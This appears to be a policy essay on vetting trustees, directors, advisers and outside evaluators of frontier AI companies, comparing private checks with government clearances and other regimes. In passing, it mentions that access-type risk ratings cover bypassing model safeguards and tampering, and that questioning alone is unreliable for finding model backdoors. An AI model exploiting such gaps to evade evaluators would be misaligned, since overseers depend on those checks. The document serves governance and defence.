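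The rules are more elaborate for one of the Trust's four directors, whom 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) identifies as "designated". When the Trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and send the decision to an employee vote. Nasdaq usually requires such a committee to be independent. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls its board, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

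An employee vote would be a poor way to settle a security concern about a director. The company would have to either show many employees a file on the candidate's family and finances or ask them to vote without seeing it. The voters also work for the executives the director would supervise.

Delay can have much the same effect as refusal. Before the listing, according to loops, the chief executive could break a tied vote on the board. Under that rule, a seat left empty during long security checks gives the chief executive more power, even if no candidate is refused.

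The company has ways to deal with a dangerous trustee. According to the lawyers' article, the company can enforce the Trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the filing, that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. But these are drastic remedies for one indiscreet trustee, and a company might prefer to stop sending that person documents. A procedure for such cases would be better.

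### The Oversight Board's published rules

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. A Delaware purpose trust, the same kind as Anthropic's, funds and manages the board. The Oversight Board (2026) has published the trust agreement, which contains a procedure worth copying and some powers an AI company should avoid.

Meta appoints the trustees, up to six of them, and names the chair. Trustees serve a first term of two years and later terms of three. Meta can, without giving a reason, tell a trustee to resign in the last six months of any term or the first 12 months of a renewed term. An amendment in December 2025 extended the latter period from six months to 12. Meta therefore has this power for half of a renewed three-year term.

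Meta can also remove a trustee if someone files a complaint with the police or a similar authority, in any country, accusing the trustee of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or certain crimes. The complaint doesn't have to be true or lead to charges. If an AI company copied this rule, anyone with a grudge, including a foreign government, could give the company an excuse to remove a trustee.

The disqualification procedure is much better. Before starting, and again every year, each trustee attests that none of the disqualifying conditions in a written policy applies to them. If Meta learns or reasonably believes that one does, it must investigate promptly and present its findings to the other trustees. They can also run their own investigation before deciding whether the condition exists. If they decide it does, the trustee must leave unless Meta and the other trustees both agree to an exception.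 They can't exempt a serving trustee from the part of the policy on government sanctions and violations of specific laws.

This arrangement lets the company raise a concern without making the final decision, and it makes favouritism harder. Under the version attached to the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), trustees attested to Meta each year that they knew of no conflicts of interest except any Meta had approved, and Meta could approve a conflict by itself. For the conditions in the newer policy, Meta needs the other trustees to agree.

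But the section on disqualification gives the trustee no right to see Meta's findings or reply to them, and it provides no outside appeal. The trustee might be able to go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which oversees the trust, but that would be slow and public. Meta can also avoid the procedure by waiting for the right month and directing the trustee to resign. The Oversight Board deals with online posts, so its experience is weak evidence of how well trustees would judge whether a colleague might leak a weapons evaluation.

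### Four possible deciders

An AI company could give the decision to its own security office, to the oversight body, to an independent vetting firm or panel, or to a body that several companies share.

| Decider | Who pays | Who sees the file | What happens if it disagrees with the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's security office | The company | Security staff and perhaps executives | Executives can overrule it |
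| Oversight body | The body, usually with the company's money | The candidate's future colleagues | It can appoint the person, but the company may withhold findings |
| Independent firm or panel | The company or the oversight body | The firm or panel, which can pass on only its conclusion | The contract determines whether the company must comply |
| Shared industry body | Its member companies | The body's staff | The company can ignore the decision unless members have agreed to be bound |

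The security office knows the most about the threats and how much damage a leak would do, but it also has the strongest incentive to refuse. A company that holds records of a trustee's debts, divorce and relatives abroad also has some leverage over the person who is supposed to supervise it, even if it never mentions those records.

An oversight body has the best reason to protect its independence, but it may be too lenient with a candidate its members already know. Its members may also lack the expertise to assess a security file. Fontaine could probably read one with some confidence, because he has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, a Pentagon advisory group. It is less clear that an astrophysicist or a central banker could. It is also awkward for candidates to show their bank statements to future colleagues.

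An independent firm has the expertise and no stake in the company's next model, but like any consultant, it has a reason to please whoever chooses and pays it. An experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests how much this can matter. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a system in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule. Vetting a person also involves more judgement than measuring pollution. Still, it would be sensible to let the trustees choose the vetting panel and to have the company pay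 for several years in advance, with no right to cancel.

A shared industry body would see more cases than any single company and could treat them more consistently. An evaluator who works for five developers could fill in one form instead of five. The leading companies exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, which would be an obvious host. But its members share an interest in mild oversight, and one mistaken refusal could shut someone out of the whole industry. Competitors that jointly refuse to deal with a person may also violate antitrust law.

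For trustees and independent directors, the best arrangement is probably for a small independent panel to read the file and tell the oversight body only whether the person is suitable, suitable with conditions or unsuitable. The security office could submit a written objection, and the oversight body would decide. A company that still wanted to withhold findings from a new trustee or director would have to persuade the panel.

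Evaluators and advisers are different because the company signs their contracts and will probably insist on deciding for itself. It should at least let anyone it refuses on security grounds appeal to the same panel.

### What a refused candidate should get

The minimum safeguards are fairly cheap:

1. **Written criteria.** The company should publish them before it considers anyone, so that it can't fit them to a particular person.
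2. **Reasons.** These should be specific enough to answer. "You visit close relatives in China every year" is a reason, whereas "security concerns" is not.
3. **A chance to correct errors.** The candidate should get this before the decision is final. Federal law already requires a version of it for job candidates when a screening firm has supplied the report.
4. **Outside review.** The reviewer should see the whole file, have had no part in the decision and be able to reverse it.
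5. **Published counts.** The company should report how many people it vetted, refused and gave limited access. It should also report how many it accepted over the security office's objection, since a count of refusals alone would not reveal favouritism.

If a company has one trustee vacancy in a year and reports one refusal, journalists will soon work out who was refused. To protect that person's identity, the company could report a single total for trustees, directors, advisers and evaluators, or combine two or three years of refusals.

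American nuclear power plants already provide some of these safeguards. Federal rules require a plant's operator, often a private company, to tell workers why it has refused them unescorted access. The operator must also consider any further information they provide and offer an impartial review by its own management. An internal review may be good enough for a plant worker, but it would not be for a trustee, because a trustee's job is to check the management.

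Security officers can object to giving reasons on the same grounds that Lyons gave the Senate for keeping reports from candidates: an explanation might expose a source or tip off a foreign agent. It might also help the next agent prepare a better story. (Companies also worry that a written reason will end up in a lawsuit, but that is a different concern and should not count as a security one.)

The objection is weaker for a company than for a government. A company's file on a candidate consists largely of court records, publications and the candidate's own answers, so the company usually has little to hide. When a source is confidential, the company can often tell the candidate what the source said without naming them. For example, if the company says "We have been told that you shared a draft report outside your team in 2024", the candidate can explain that the team leader had approved it.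 If the team had only three members, the candidate may guess who complained, so the company should warn referees that it can't promise complete secrecy.

In a few harder cases, a vetting panel could appoint a special advocate, as British courts sometimes do. Special advocates are security-cleared lawyers who see secret evidence and argue on behalf of someone who can't see it. They generally can't discuss the evidence with that person after seeing it, so they may never hear the innocent explanation. If a company seriously suspects espionage, it should call the FBI and may have to delay giving reasons while agents investigate. The panel should approve the delay and set an end date, so that the company can't use an investigation to refuse someone indefinitely.

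If the company refused Professor Zhao, it could tell her almost all of its reasons, because her visits and phone calls are on her own form and the university's place on the Entity List is public. The company might withhold the name of a former colleague who called her careless with documents, but it could still tell her the allegation and let her answer it. The panel should also ask whether the company has accepted any other adviser with parents in China, and whether that adviser had been as critical of its last round of tests.

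## Matching the depth of checks to what a person will see

A company with doubts about Professor Zhao can check her more thoroughly or show her less instead of refusing her outright. How much it should check or withhold depends on what she could do with the access.

The usual principle is that people who could cause more harm should be checked more thoroughly. Suppose a deeper check costs $5,000 and lowers the chance that an overseer leaks from 1% to 0.8%. The check is worth its price if a leak would do more than $2.5 million of damage (5,000 ÷ 0.002). A leaked summary of test scores might not do that much damage, but a stolen model would do far more. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so a company can't use this formula to set its checks. But it can usually rank its overseers by how much harm each could do, which is enough to decide whom to check more closely.

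Deeper checks also intrude on the overseer's family and give the company more leverage over the overseer, so a light check is better when it is enough.

The depth of checks should depend on a person's access, regardless of rank. A former cabinet secretary who reads a four-page summary needs less checking than an unknown contractor who can alter an unreleased model.

### Schemes for employees

Just Security proposes three levels of vetting for AI companies' foreign employees. Most would need only a check of their status under export law and a search of government lists. People who query unreleased models, or run biological or cyber tests on them, would also have their substantive contacts abroad reviewed. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

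An outside evaluator would fit the middle level fairly well. A trustee is harder to place, because the levels depend on what someone can do with the company's computer systems and a trustee mostly reads. The proposal also covers only foreign nationals, although American trustees can leak information too.

A more elaborate scheme comes from a non-profit task force that is working out how AI companies could reach level 5, the top of the RAND security scale. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March. Its contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

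Under the draft, a company gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the company checks it against sources it can lawfully use. At levels 4 and 5, the company also interviews the person and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1, falling to every 13 months at level 5.

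Obligations also grow with the level. People at the lowest level sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring. Level 3 adds limits on second jobs and a duty to report foreign contacts, level 4 adds a requirement to give notice of travel, and level 5 adds restrictions that last after the person leaves. Only people at level 5 may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and they must go in pairs.

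Repeat checks come at nearly the same intervals at every level, so the levels differ mainly in their interviews and obligations. Some of those obligations suit only employees. For example, a limit on second jobs makes little sense for a trustee, whose work for the AI company is already a second job. The scheme is also unfinished. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later working text, describes vetting at the highest levels as "an active area of research".

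### The taskforce on outside evaluators

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce specifically on outsiders' access to frontier AI. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three workshops and on consultations with individual experts. These involved 39 people in all, some of them from AI companies. Google, whose models outside evaluators test, funded the project.

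The taskforce identified seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of how the company built it
- tampering with it
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

It then rated each combination of these risks and six broad types of access, which range from asking the model questions to changing its internals. A "High" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access.

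Changing a model's internals was rated riskiest, with high ratings for tampering, bypassing safeguards, lingering access and real-world misuse. Asking the model questions got a high rating only for bypassing safeguards, and reading evaluation results got one only for accidental exposure.

The rating for evaluation results matters most for trustees and advisers, because their work is mostly reading results. If the rating is right, the main risk is that they will be careless, and an hour of security training and a company laptop would probably reduce that risk more than deeper vetting would.

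Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. One of their real examples involves outsiders. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had chosen the recipients but had not restricted what they could do with the files.

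The taskforce makes developers and evaluators jointly responsible for screening personnel, vetting third parties, security training and removing access when the work ends. Contracts should also require an assessment of the evaluator's security before the evaluator gets access. Evaluators have no sole responsibilities, but developers alone approve access on a need-to-know basis and set access tiers, which can depend on an evaluator's clearance.

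These are sensible headings, but the list of measures does not specify what the screening should involve, or whether someone who reads results needs less of it than someone who can alter the model. "Joint" responsibility also leaves unclear who keeps the screening records. It would probably be best for an organisation such as METR to vet its own researchers to an agreed standard and certify the result to the developer. The developer would then have assurance without keeping files on its critics' private lives.

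### A table for overseers

The table below is an original illustration of how the principle could apply to overseers, not a published standard. Each row adds its checks to those in the rows above, and everyone also makes a yearly declaration.

| Overseer and access | Harm possible | Checks warranted | Time between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee who reads a summary | Rivals or traders learn roughly what the next model can do | Identity, sanctions lists, press search, declaration of financial and foreign ties | 5 years |
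| Adviser who reads full test results | Attackers learn which safeguards fail and how | Court records, calls to former colleagues, foreign-influence questionnaire compared with public records | 3 years |
| Evaluator who can question an unreleased model with its safeguards off | The evaluator obtains dangerous instructions, or copies the model's abilities by questioning it on a huge scale | Contracts for foreign posts and grants, review of the evaluator's own security | 18 months |
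| Evaluator who can copy or change the model's internals | Theft of the model, or hidden sabotage that affects every later user | Long interview with the candidate, more referees, personal finances | 12 months |

A person's row depends on their access, not their job title. Anthropic's trustees receive the full Risk Report, so they belong in the second row. The company should also count what a trustee has already seen, because someone who has read four summaries a year for three years may be able to piece together things that no single summary revealed.

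The intervals between checks are the most arbitrary part. The longest comes from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025), which covers the people who look after the master key that protects the internet's system of domain names. Some are staff, while others are contractors or representatives of the wider internet community, so they resemble overseers more than a company's engineers do. A screening firm checks their criminal history, references and finances at least every five years, as far as national law allows. The long gap may be acceptable because IANA's procedures require several people to act together, although IANA warns in the policy that this protection fails if the vetting is poor. The 18 and 12 months for evaluators are close to the intervals in the SL5 draft. The three years for advisers has no such source and was chosen to fall between 18 months and five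 years.

The last row should apply to very few people. If an evaluation team has six members and only one needs to change the model's internals, the other five can stay in the third row.

### Showing less instead of checking more

Someone who never sees a dangerous detail can't leak it. Limits on access can therefore replace some vetting, and they help even if the candidate lied on the form or if someone steals an honest overseer's password. But an overseer who sees less may judge the company less well.

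*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews what evaluators lose when a company restricts their access to a model, their information about it or their time. The paper draws on earlier research and company practice and contains no new experiment, so it is better evidence that these restrictions weaken evaluators' judgement than of how much they weaken it.

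A company can give an overseer a summary that includes the test scores but leaves out the laboratory steps or the exact wording that got past a safeguard. But full transcripts can show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the company tested it badly.

Suppose Professor Zhao reads in a summary that a model solved 40% of a set of laboratory problems, and that the company would add safeguards at 60%. She hasn't seen the transcripts, which show that the model was on the right track in another 25% of the problems when the testing software cut it off. If it would have solved those too, its true score is 65%, and the summary led her to the wrong conclusion even though every number in it was accurate.

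A summary should keep the numbers, the thresholds and any internal disagreement, and remove only what would help an attacker. The overseers could also choose one thoroughly vetted person to read the full version and confirm that the summary omits nothing important. Anthropic can rely less on summaries with the external reviewers of its Risk Reports, because it has promised not to withhold material from them merely to reduce the risk of a leak.

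A company can let the overseer read everything in a supervised room but not take copies away. Charnock and colleagues list document rooms and escorts among the safeguards that other industries routinely use. This arrangement limits the overseer's judgement less than a summary does, but it is still inconvenient. A trustee in Massachusetts has to travel to the room, can't ring a colleague about a strange result, and may not remember last quarter's figures well enough to notice that one has changed. The company can help by renting a room near the trustee and storing the trustee's notes there in a locked box.

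Security rules differ on whether an escort can replace vetting. IANA lets contractors enter its secure facilities without passing a background check if a trusted person supervises them throughout. A model biosecurity policy from Sandia National Laboratories (2025), an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, requires institutions to both screen and escort non-employees. Sandia's approach is safer for visitors who come to read, because they can remember what they read even if an escort stops them from photographing it.

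A locked-down company laptop makes copying harder, and the company can erase it if it goes missing. For evaluators, the equivalent is working on the model through the company's servers, which the weights never leave. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators can do some fairly deep tests this way.

The main drawback is that overseers have less privacy from the company. The laptop's records could reveal which weakness a trustee has been reading about before a board meeting, and the server's records contain every question an evaluator asks. A company that knows the questions could prepare its next model for them. But the records are useful after a leak, so an outside firm could hold them and release them only to investigate a specific incident.

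A company can let an evaluator question a model without seeing its internals, which removes the easiest way to steal the model. But no evaluator can try every question, and Charnock and colleagues report that questioning alone has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Extra documents can't fully make up for this, since some backdoors would be very hard to find by questioning even if the evaluator had all the training data. If a company restricts an evaluator for security reasons, the published report should list the tests the evaluator could not run.

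Evaluators given one to three weeks often find only obvious problems because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

Short time limits on access are also a poor substitute for vetting, since a disloyal evaluator can copy a document on the first morning. They do prevent a forgotten account from still working a year later, so the company should make accounts expire automatically and renew them promptly if the evaluation runs over.

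The best combination for Professor Zhao might be to read the full results in a reading room, with the most dangerous laboratory details blacked out. She could then check the testing methods, and anyone who threatened her parents could get less information from her.

### Keeping the checks up to date

A check covers a person only up to the day it ends. Continuous vetting means repeated or automatic checks after that. Governments can search closed records automatically, but private companies can't, so when they vet part-time outsiders they have to rely mainly on what those people report.

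The simplest tool is a yearly declaration. Thiergart and colleagues propose that people re-sign their access agreements at least once a year, and the overseer could update the vetting form at the same time. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so they could do this when they are reappointed. Sending people last year's answers to correct saves time, but some will sign without reading them, so a ten-minute call about what has changed would catch more.

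Some changes shouldn't wait for the yearly form. An overseer should report any of these within about two weeks:

- a new job, board seat or consulting contract
- a new grant or large investment
- a foreign post, or a long stay in a country that worries the company
- a close relative who starts working for a foreign government or a rival

Overseers should report a lost device, or a stranger who asks odd questions about the company's models, the same day.

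The company should respond in proportion to what has changed. If Professor Zhao wins a grant from a foundation in Singapore in 2028, the company should ask where the foundation gets its money and what she has promised in return. The grant gives it no reason to look into her parents again. A move to more sensitive access, however, should lead to the fuller check in the new row before the access begins.

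People who want to hide a tie won't report it, so the company can repeat the cheap searches every year. These include checks of sanctions lists, court dockets, company registries and the funders named in an academic's new papers. Overseers should agree to this at the outset. Legal rules on consent and disclosure may apply again each time the company orders a report from a screening firm.

A fixed timetable also protects the overseer. Without one, a company could start a new investigation the week after a critical report. The company should publish a list of what can trigger a new investigation, record which trigger applied, and tell the independent panel about any check outside the timetable.

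Access should end when the role does. IANA requires departing staff and contractors to return keys and badges, and has administrators cancel their access rights as soon as possible and change any lock combinations. Hurel and colleagues add a search for dormant evaluation accounts. For a trustee, the company should also check mailing lists and shared folders, which are easy to forget. The AI company may not hear that a researcher has left an evaluation group, so the contract should require the group to report the departure the same day.

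An overseer who leaves will still remember the findings. A confidentiality agreement helps, and the company can also make some of that knowledge useless. For example, if a trustee has read that the backup servers accept a password without a second form of identification, the company should fix the servers before the trustee leaves.

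## What a government clearance adds, and systems that mix public and private vetting

Private checks could not show whether Chinese intelligence had taken an interest in Professor Zhao's parents, but the US government might know. It investigates people for security clearances, and in a few industries it also helps private organisations vet people without clearances. In these mixed systems, a government supplies records or a judgement, which a private body uses to decide who gets access.

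### How a US clearance works

A person can apply for a clearance only if a federal agency, or a company with a classified contract, sponsors them and shows that they need to see classified information. Contractors may not request clearances just to have a pool of approved people on hand.

Most outside overseers would fail this first step, however trustworthy they are. The government can generally classify information only if it owns or controls the information or had someone produce it. Anthropic's Risk Report belongs to Anthropic, so a trustee needs no clearance to read it and can't get one for that purpose. If an AI company does classified work, the chair of its board will normally need a clearance, but an evaluator who tests the company's commercial models still won't qualify for one. Only US citizens can get clearances, though a few non-citizens can get a limited form of access.

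A sponsored candidate fills in a questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86. It is more than 100 pages long and covers homes, jobs, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests, mostly over the past seven or ten years. A simpler form is slowly coming into use, but agencies collected only a little over 300 copies of it between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform.

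Lying on the clearance form is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors used the same law against Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist who lied to Pentagon investigators. Someone who lies on an AI company's form could lose the role and perhaps be sued, but usually wouldn't face prison.

Candidates may refuse to answer a question. If they do, the Department of Defense directive *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), which governs most contractors' cases, allows officials to drop the application and revoke any clearance the person already holds.

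The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs most of the investigations and, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025), makes 85% of the government's clearance decisions. It sends the FBI the candidate's fingerprints, which avoids most of the confusion over common names. Police forces and courts must give federal investigators the candidate's criminal records, including many that a judge has sealed. Investigators can also ask the intelligence agencies what they hold on the candidate, and search immigration files and banks' reports of suspicious payments.

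For a Top Secret clearance, an investigator interviews the candidate in person and then talks to colleagues, neighbours and former spouses, including people the candidate did not name. The people the investigator contacts don't have to cooperate. Records from abroad are patchy for the government too, so a candidate who spent ten years in Jakarta may be nearly as hard for it to check as for a private firm.

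An adjudicator then compares the file with the thirteen guidelines in SEAD 4, two of which the company used in Professor Zhao's case. The full list is:

- A: allegiance to the United States
- B: foreign influence
- C: foreign preference
- D: sexual behaviour
- E: personal conduct, which includes honesty during the vetting
- F: finances
- G: alcohol
- H: drugs
- I: psychological conditions
- J: criminal conduct
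- K: handling of protected information
- L: outside activities
- M: use of information technology

The Defense Department's directive calls for a "common sense" judgement that considers how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, and whether it is likely to happen again. A bankruptcy after a divorce eight years ago may do little harm to an application, but hiding it could lead to a denial.

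### Vetting after approval

Until recently, investigators reinvestigated each cleared person about every five years. DCSA ended almost all of these reinvestigations in June 2026. Computers now search government and commercial records continuously, and staff follow up on anything new, such as an arrest. Contractors' employees must also update their questionnaire every five years, according to DCSA (2026).

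The system covers close to a million contractor staff. (ClearanceJobs reports 984,000 and ExecutiveGov reports 948,000, apparently from the same briefing, so one of them probably swapped two digits.) It also produces more alerts than investigators can comfortably handle. Pending investigations that began with an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. Contractors told DCSA that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new project, and that nobody will say when it will be resolved.

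A private company gets no such alerts, but with only 30 overseers it can look into an unusual court filing the same day.

### The right to appeal

Contractors' employees have had fairly strong rights to appeal clearance decisions since 1960. In 1959, the Supreme Court sided with William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who lost his clearance and his job over statements from informants he never got to question. President Eisenhower responded with the executive order that still governs these cases.

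Before the government makes a final decision to refuse a clearance, it must give the candidate specific written reasons. The candidate can answer them and, at a hearing before an administrative judge, bring a lawyer, present evidence and cross-examine the witnesses against them. The losing side can go to an appeal board.

There are several exceptions. The government can rely on a confidential intelligence informant without producing that person. In that case, it must give the candidate a summary, and only the head of the department can make the final refusal. The defence secretary can skip the hearing by finding that it would endanger national security. The directive also doesn't cover access to the most tightly held intelligence. Courts sometimes consider whether officials followed their own procedures, but they rarely question the security judgement.

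Clearance proceedings generally stop if the candidate no longer needs access, unless a hearing has begun, an official has issued a decision, or a person with a suspended clearance asks in writing to continue. A company could therefore end an awkward director's case by withdrawing its sponsorship before the director has had a chance to answer the allegations. An appeals process for AI overseers should let the overseer finish an appeal even after the company withdraws the offer.

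### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs reports these latest averages, in days, for contractors' staff applying for a first clearance:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation, so most of the delay comes after investigators have collected the facts.

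These figures look worse than older ones partly because officials used to leave out the slowest 10% of cases. The Performance Accountability Council still reports both versions for investigations into people in high-risk posts across the government, which took 67 days by the old method and 82 by the new one. GAO also found that an error in how agencies measured time affected 95% of completed clearances, and that much of what agencies told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 was too optimistic.

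AI may speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June a DCSA official described using AI for many small decisions that a human then reviews. But average processing times suggest that few applicants get through the whole process in hours yet.

About 80% of the people the government vets start work before their full background check ends. They start on a preliminary decision based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick searches. Only half of agencies supplied data for the 80% estimate, and those that did took about 24 days on average to make the preliminary decision for high-risk posts. An AI company could similarly show a new adviser summaries while it finishes the checks required for access to full test results.

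Overseers would find it hard to wait for the complete clearance process. If Professor Dobson's review of a model had to wait for a Top Secret clearance requested on 4 January 2027, she could expect to start around 4 September, six months after the review was supposed to end. A trustee on a one-year term would spend two-thirds of the term waiting.

### Clearance and private vetting compared

| | Government clearance | Private vetting |
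|---|---|---|
| Records | Public records, fingerprint matches, many sealed files, intelligence holdings | Public records, commercial databases, whatever the candidate supplies |
| Legal power | Police and courts must hand over criminal records | None, though the company can refuse a candidate who won't answer |
| Lying on the form | Up to five years in prison | Loss of the role, possibly a lawsuit |
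| Leaking | Prison for disclosing classified information | Damages, and prison in some cases of trade-secret theft |
| Recognition elsewhere | Other agencies usually accept it | Each company usually starts again |
| Appeal | Reasons, a hearing and an appeal board, with exceptions | Whatever the company offers |

The penalties for leaking depend mainly on the information leaked, not on whether the person has a clearance. If a trustee with a Top Secret clearance leaks an unclassified Anthropic report, the leak is still not a disclosure of classified information. The trustee might lose the clearance, which would deter someone whose career depends on it, but Bernanke or Stubbs could probably manage without one.

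Criminal law gives private secrets some protection. Stealing a trade secret can bring ten years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. These laws are better suited to the theft of a model than to a trustee's careless remark. They also protect people who confidentially report a suspected crime to an official or a lawyer. An AI company should make that exception clear in its agreements, because an overseer may need it.

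A clearance saves the most effort by sparing people repeat vetting. The Department of War takes about two days to accept someone another part of the department has already vetted. A METR researcher may have to go through vetting again at each AI company, unless the companies agree to accept the same certificate.

An AI company can learn a little from an overseer's old clearance. Paul Nakasone, for example, needed one to run the National Security Agency, so officials once investigated his background closely and approved him. But the company can't read the file, and a decision made years ago can't account for a consulting contract he might sign next month.

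### What a clearance does not test

A clearance is very weak evidence that a reviewer has no commercial conflicts of interest. Professor Dobson owns about $400,000 of shares in an AI developer, which ruled her out as the lead reviewer of a rival's model. Those shares would hardly matter in a clearance investigation, because the guideline on finances is mainly about debts, unpaid taxes and money the candidate can't explain, and her money has an obvious and legal source. If the developer she invested in were Chinese, the shares could raise a concern about foreign influence, but it is American.

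Guideline L covers one kind of conflict of interest, outside work that clashes with a person's security duties and could make a leak of classified information more likely. This includes working for a foreign company or for an American organisation that publishes on defence or foreign affairs, such as the think tank where Richard Fontaine works. An official can decide that such work poses no serious problem. The official does not ask whether the person would be lenient with a company because a foundation linked to one of its investors pays for a third of their laboratory.

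The government deals with that question separately, through ethics laws. A Pentagon official who owns shares in an aircraft maker generally has to sell them or stay out of decisions that affect the company, even if the official holds the highest clearance.

An AI company that relied on a clearance alone would therefore leave half of the vetting undone. It also wouldn't know whether the candidate understands AI or would stand up to a chief executive.

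### Nuclear power plants

American nuclear power plants are mostly in private hands, and their operators decide who may walk around inside without an escort. Two federal regulations, 10 CFR 73.56 and 73.57, set out how. The process for a new worker is roughly this:

1. The worker consents in writing and discloses their personal history.
2. The operator confirms the worker's identity, employment history and credit record, and asks people who know the worker about their character.
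3. The operator takes fingerprints and sends them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which passes them to the FBI and returns any criminal record to the operator.
4. A psychologist or psychiatrist assesses the worker.
5. A reviewing official at the plant weighs all of this and decides.

The checks continue afterwards. Workers have to report their own arrests and any worrying behaviour by colleagues, and supervisors review each worker every year. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for the most sensitive jobs.

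The limits on how an operator can use the FBI's information are the part most worth copying. An operator can't refuse someone solely because of an arrest that led to an acquittal or a dropped charge, or one more than a year old with no recorded outcome. A Minnesota school turned Joseph Cross away over a charge on which a court had acquitted him. The worker can see the record and has at least ten days to begin challenging it. An operator also may not use the record to infringe the worker's right to free speech, or to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex or age. For an AI company that might be tempted to keep out a critic, the ban on punishing speech would be at least as important as the FBI check.

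A company could adopt most of this now, but the third step would need a new law. The FBI can share criminal records with private organisations only where a law allows it. The Atomic Energy Act allows it for nuclear plants, but no equivalent law covers AI companies. Congress would have to choose an agency to forward the fingerprints to the FBI and define which roles qualify.

I would leave out the psychological assessment for trustees. A plant worker with a grudge can damage a reactor, but a trustee mostly reads documents. The assessment would also give the company medical information about a person who supervises it.

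An FBI criminal record also doesn't show whether someone has ties to foreign intelligence. It would show whether Professor Zhao has ever been arrested in Ohio, but that wasn't the concern.

A similar division of labour has gone wrong at airports, where the Transportation Security Administration vets workers and the airports issue their badges. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reports that auditors found the agency had failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 airports. Some workers got badges too early, and some kept active ones for months after a notice that should have disqualified them. If an AI company received government warnings about evaluators, it should connect them to its access system, so that a warning automatically suspends the account while someone investigates, even if it arrives over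 a holiday.

### Scientists who handle dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may work with anthrax, Ebola and other dangerous microbes and toxins in the United States. The FBI screens every scientist who will have access, even when the laboratory belongs to a university or a company.

The laboratory names the scientist to the government, and the scientist sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. The FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other databases for a fixed set of problems. It reports to the health or agriculture department, which approves or refuses access. Approval lasts up to three years.

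Some disqualifying facts are clear-cut, such as a conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, or a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. But the government can also refuse someone whom a law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being an agent of a foreign power, and private screeners cannot buy that kind of information.

Before a scientist gets access to the most dangerous microbes, the government searches its closed records, and the laboratory must also judge whether the scientist is suitable. This brings in people who know the scientist and can judge their character. The laboratory must then keep watching for problems and tell staff how to report concerns about colleagues.

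This may be the best model for evaluators who can copy an AI model or change its internals. The laboratory learns whether the scientist may have access and does not need the intelligence behind the decision. Just Security proposed a similar arrangement for foreign employees of AI companies. The check also works for many foreign scientists, so a British evaluator could go through it without US citizenship.

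An AI version would need one change, which is to let the FBI also warn that a foreign state is putting pressure on a candidate, without treating the candidate as a suspect. Professor Zhao is not suspected of being anyone's agent, and the FBI would probably have no reason to refuse her. Her risk is that somebody might threaten her parents, in which case she may need help, and refusing her would be the wrong response.

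### Outside directors at foreign-owned defence contractors

The closest match for a trustee or independent director is in the defence industry. When a foreign company owns an American contractor that handles classified work, the US government worries that the owner will use its control to get at the secrets. One solution under 32 CFR 117.11 is to put outsiders on the contractor's board.

These outside directors have to meet several conditions at once:

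- They must be US citizens who live in the United States.
- They must be able to do the job independently enough to shield the contractor from its owner.
- They must be completely disinterested, with no earlier involvement with the contractor, its affiliates or the owner, unless the government agrees to an exception in advance and in writing.
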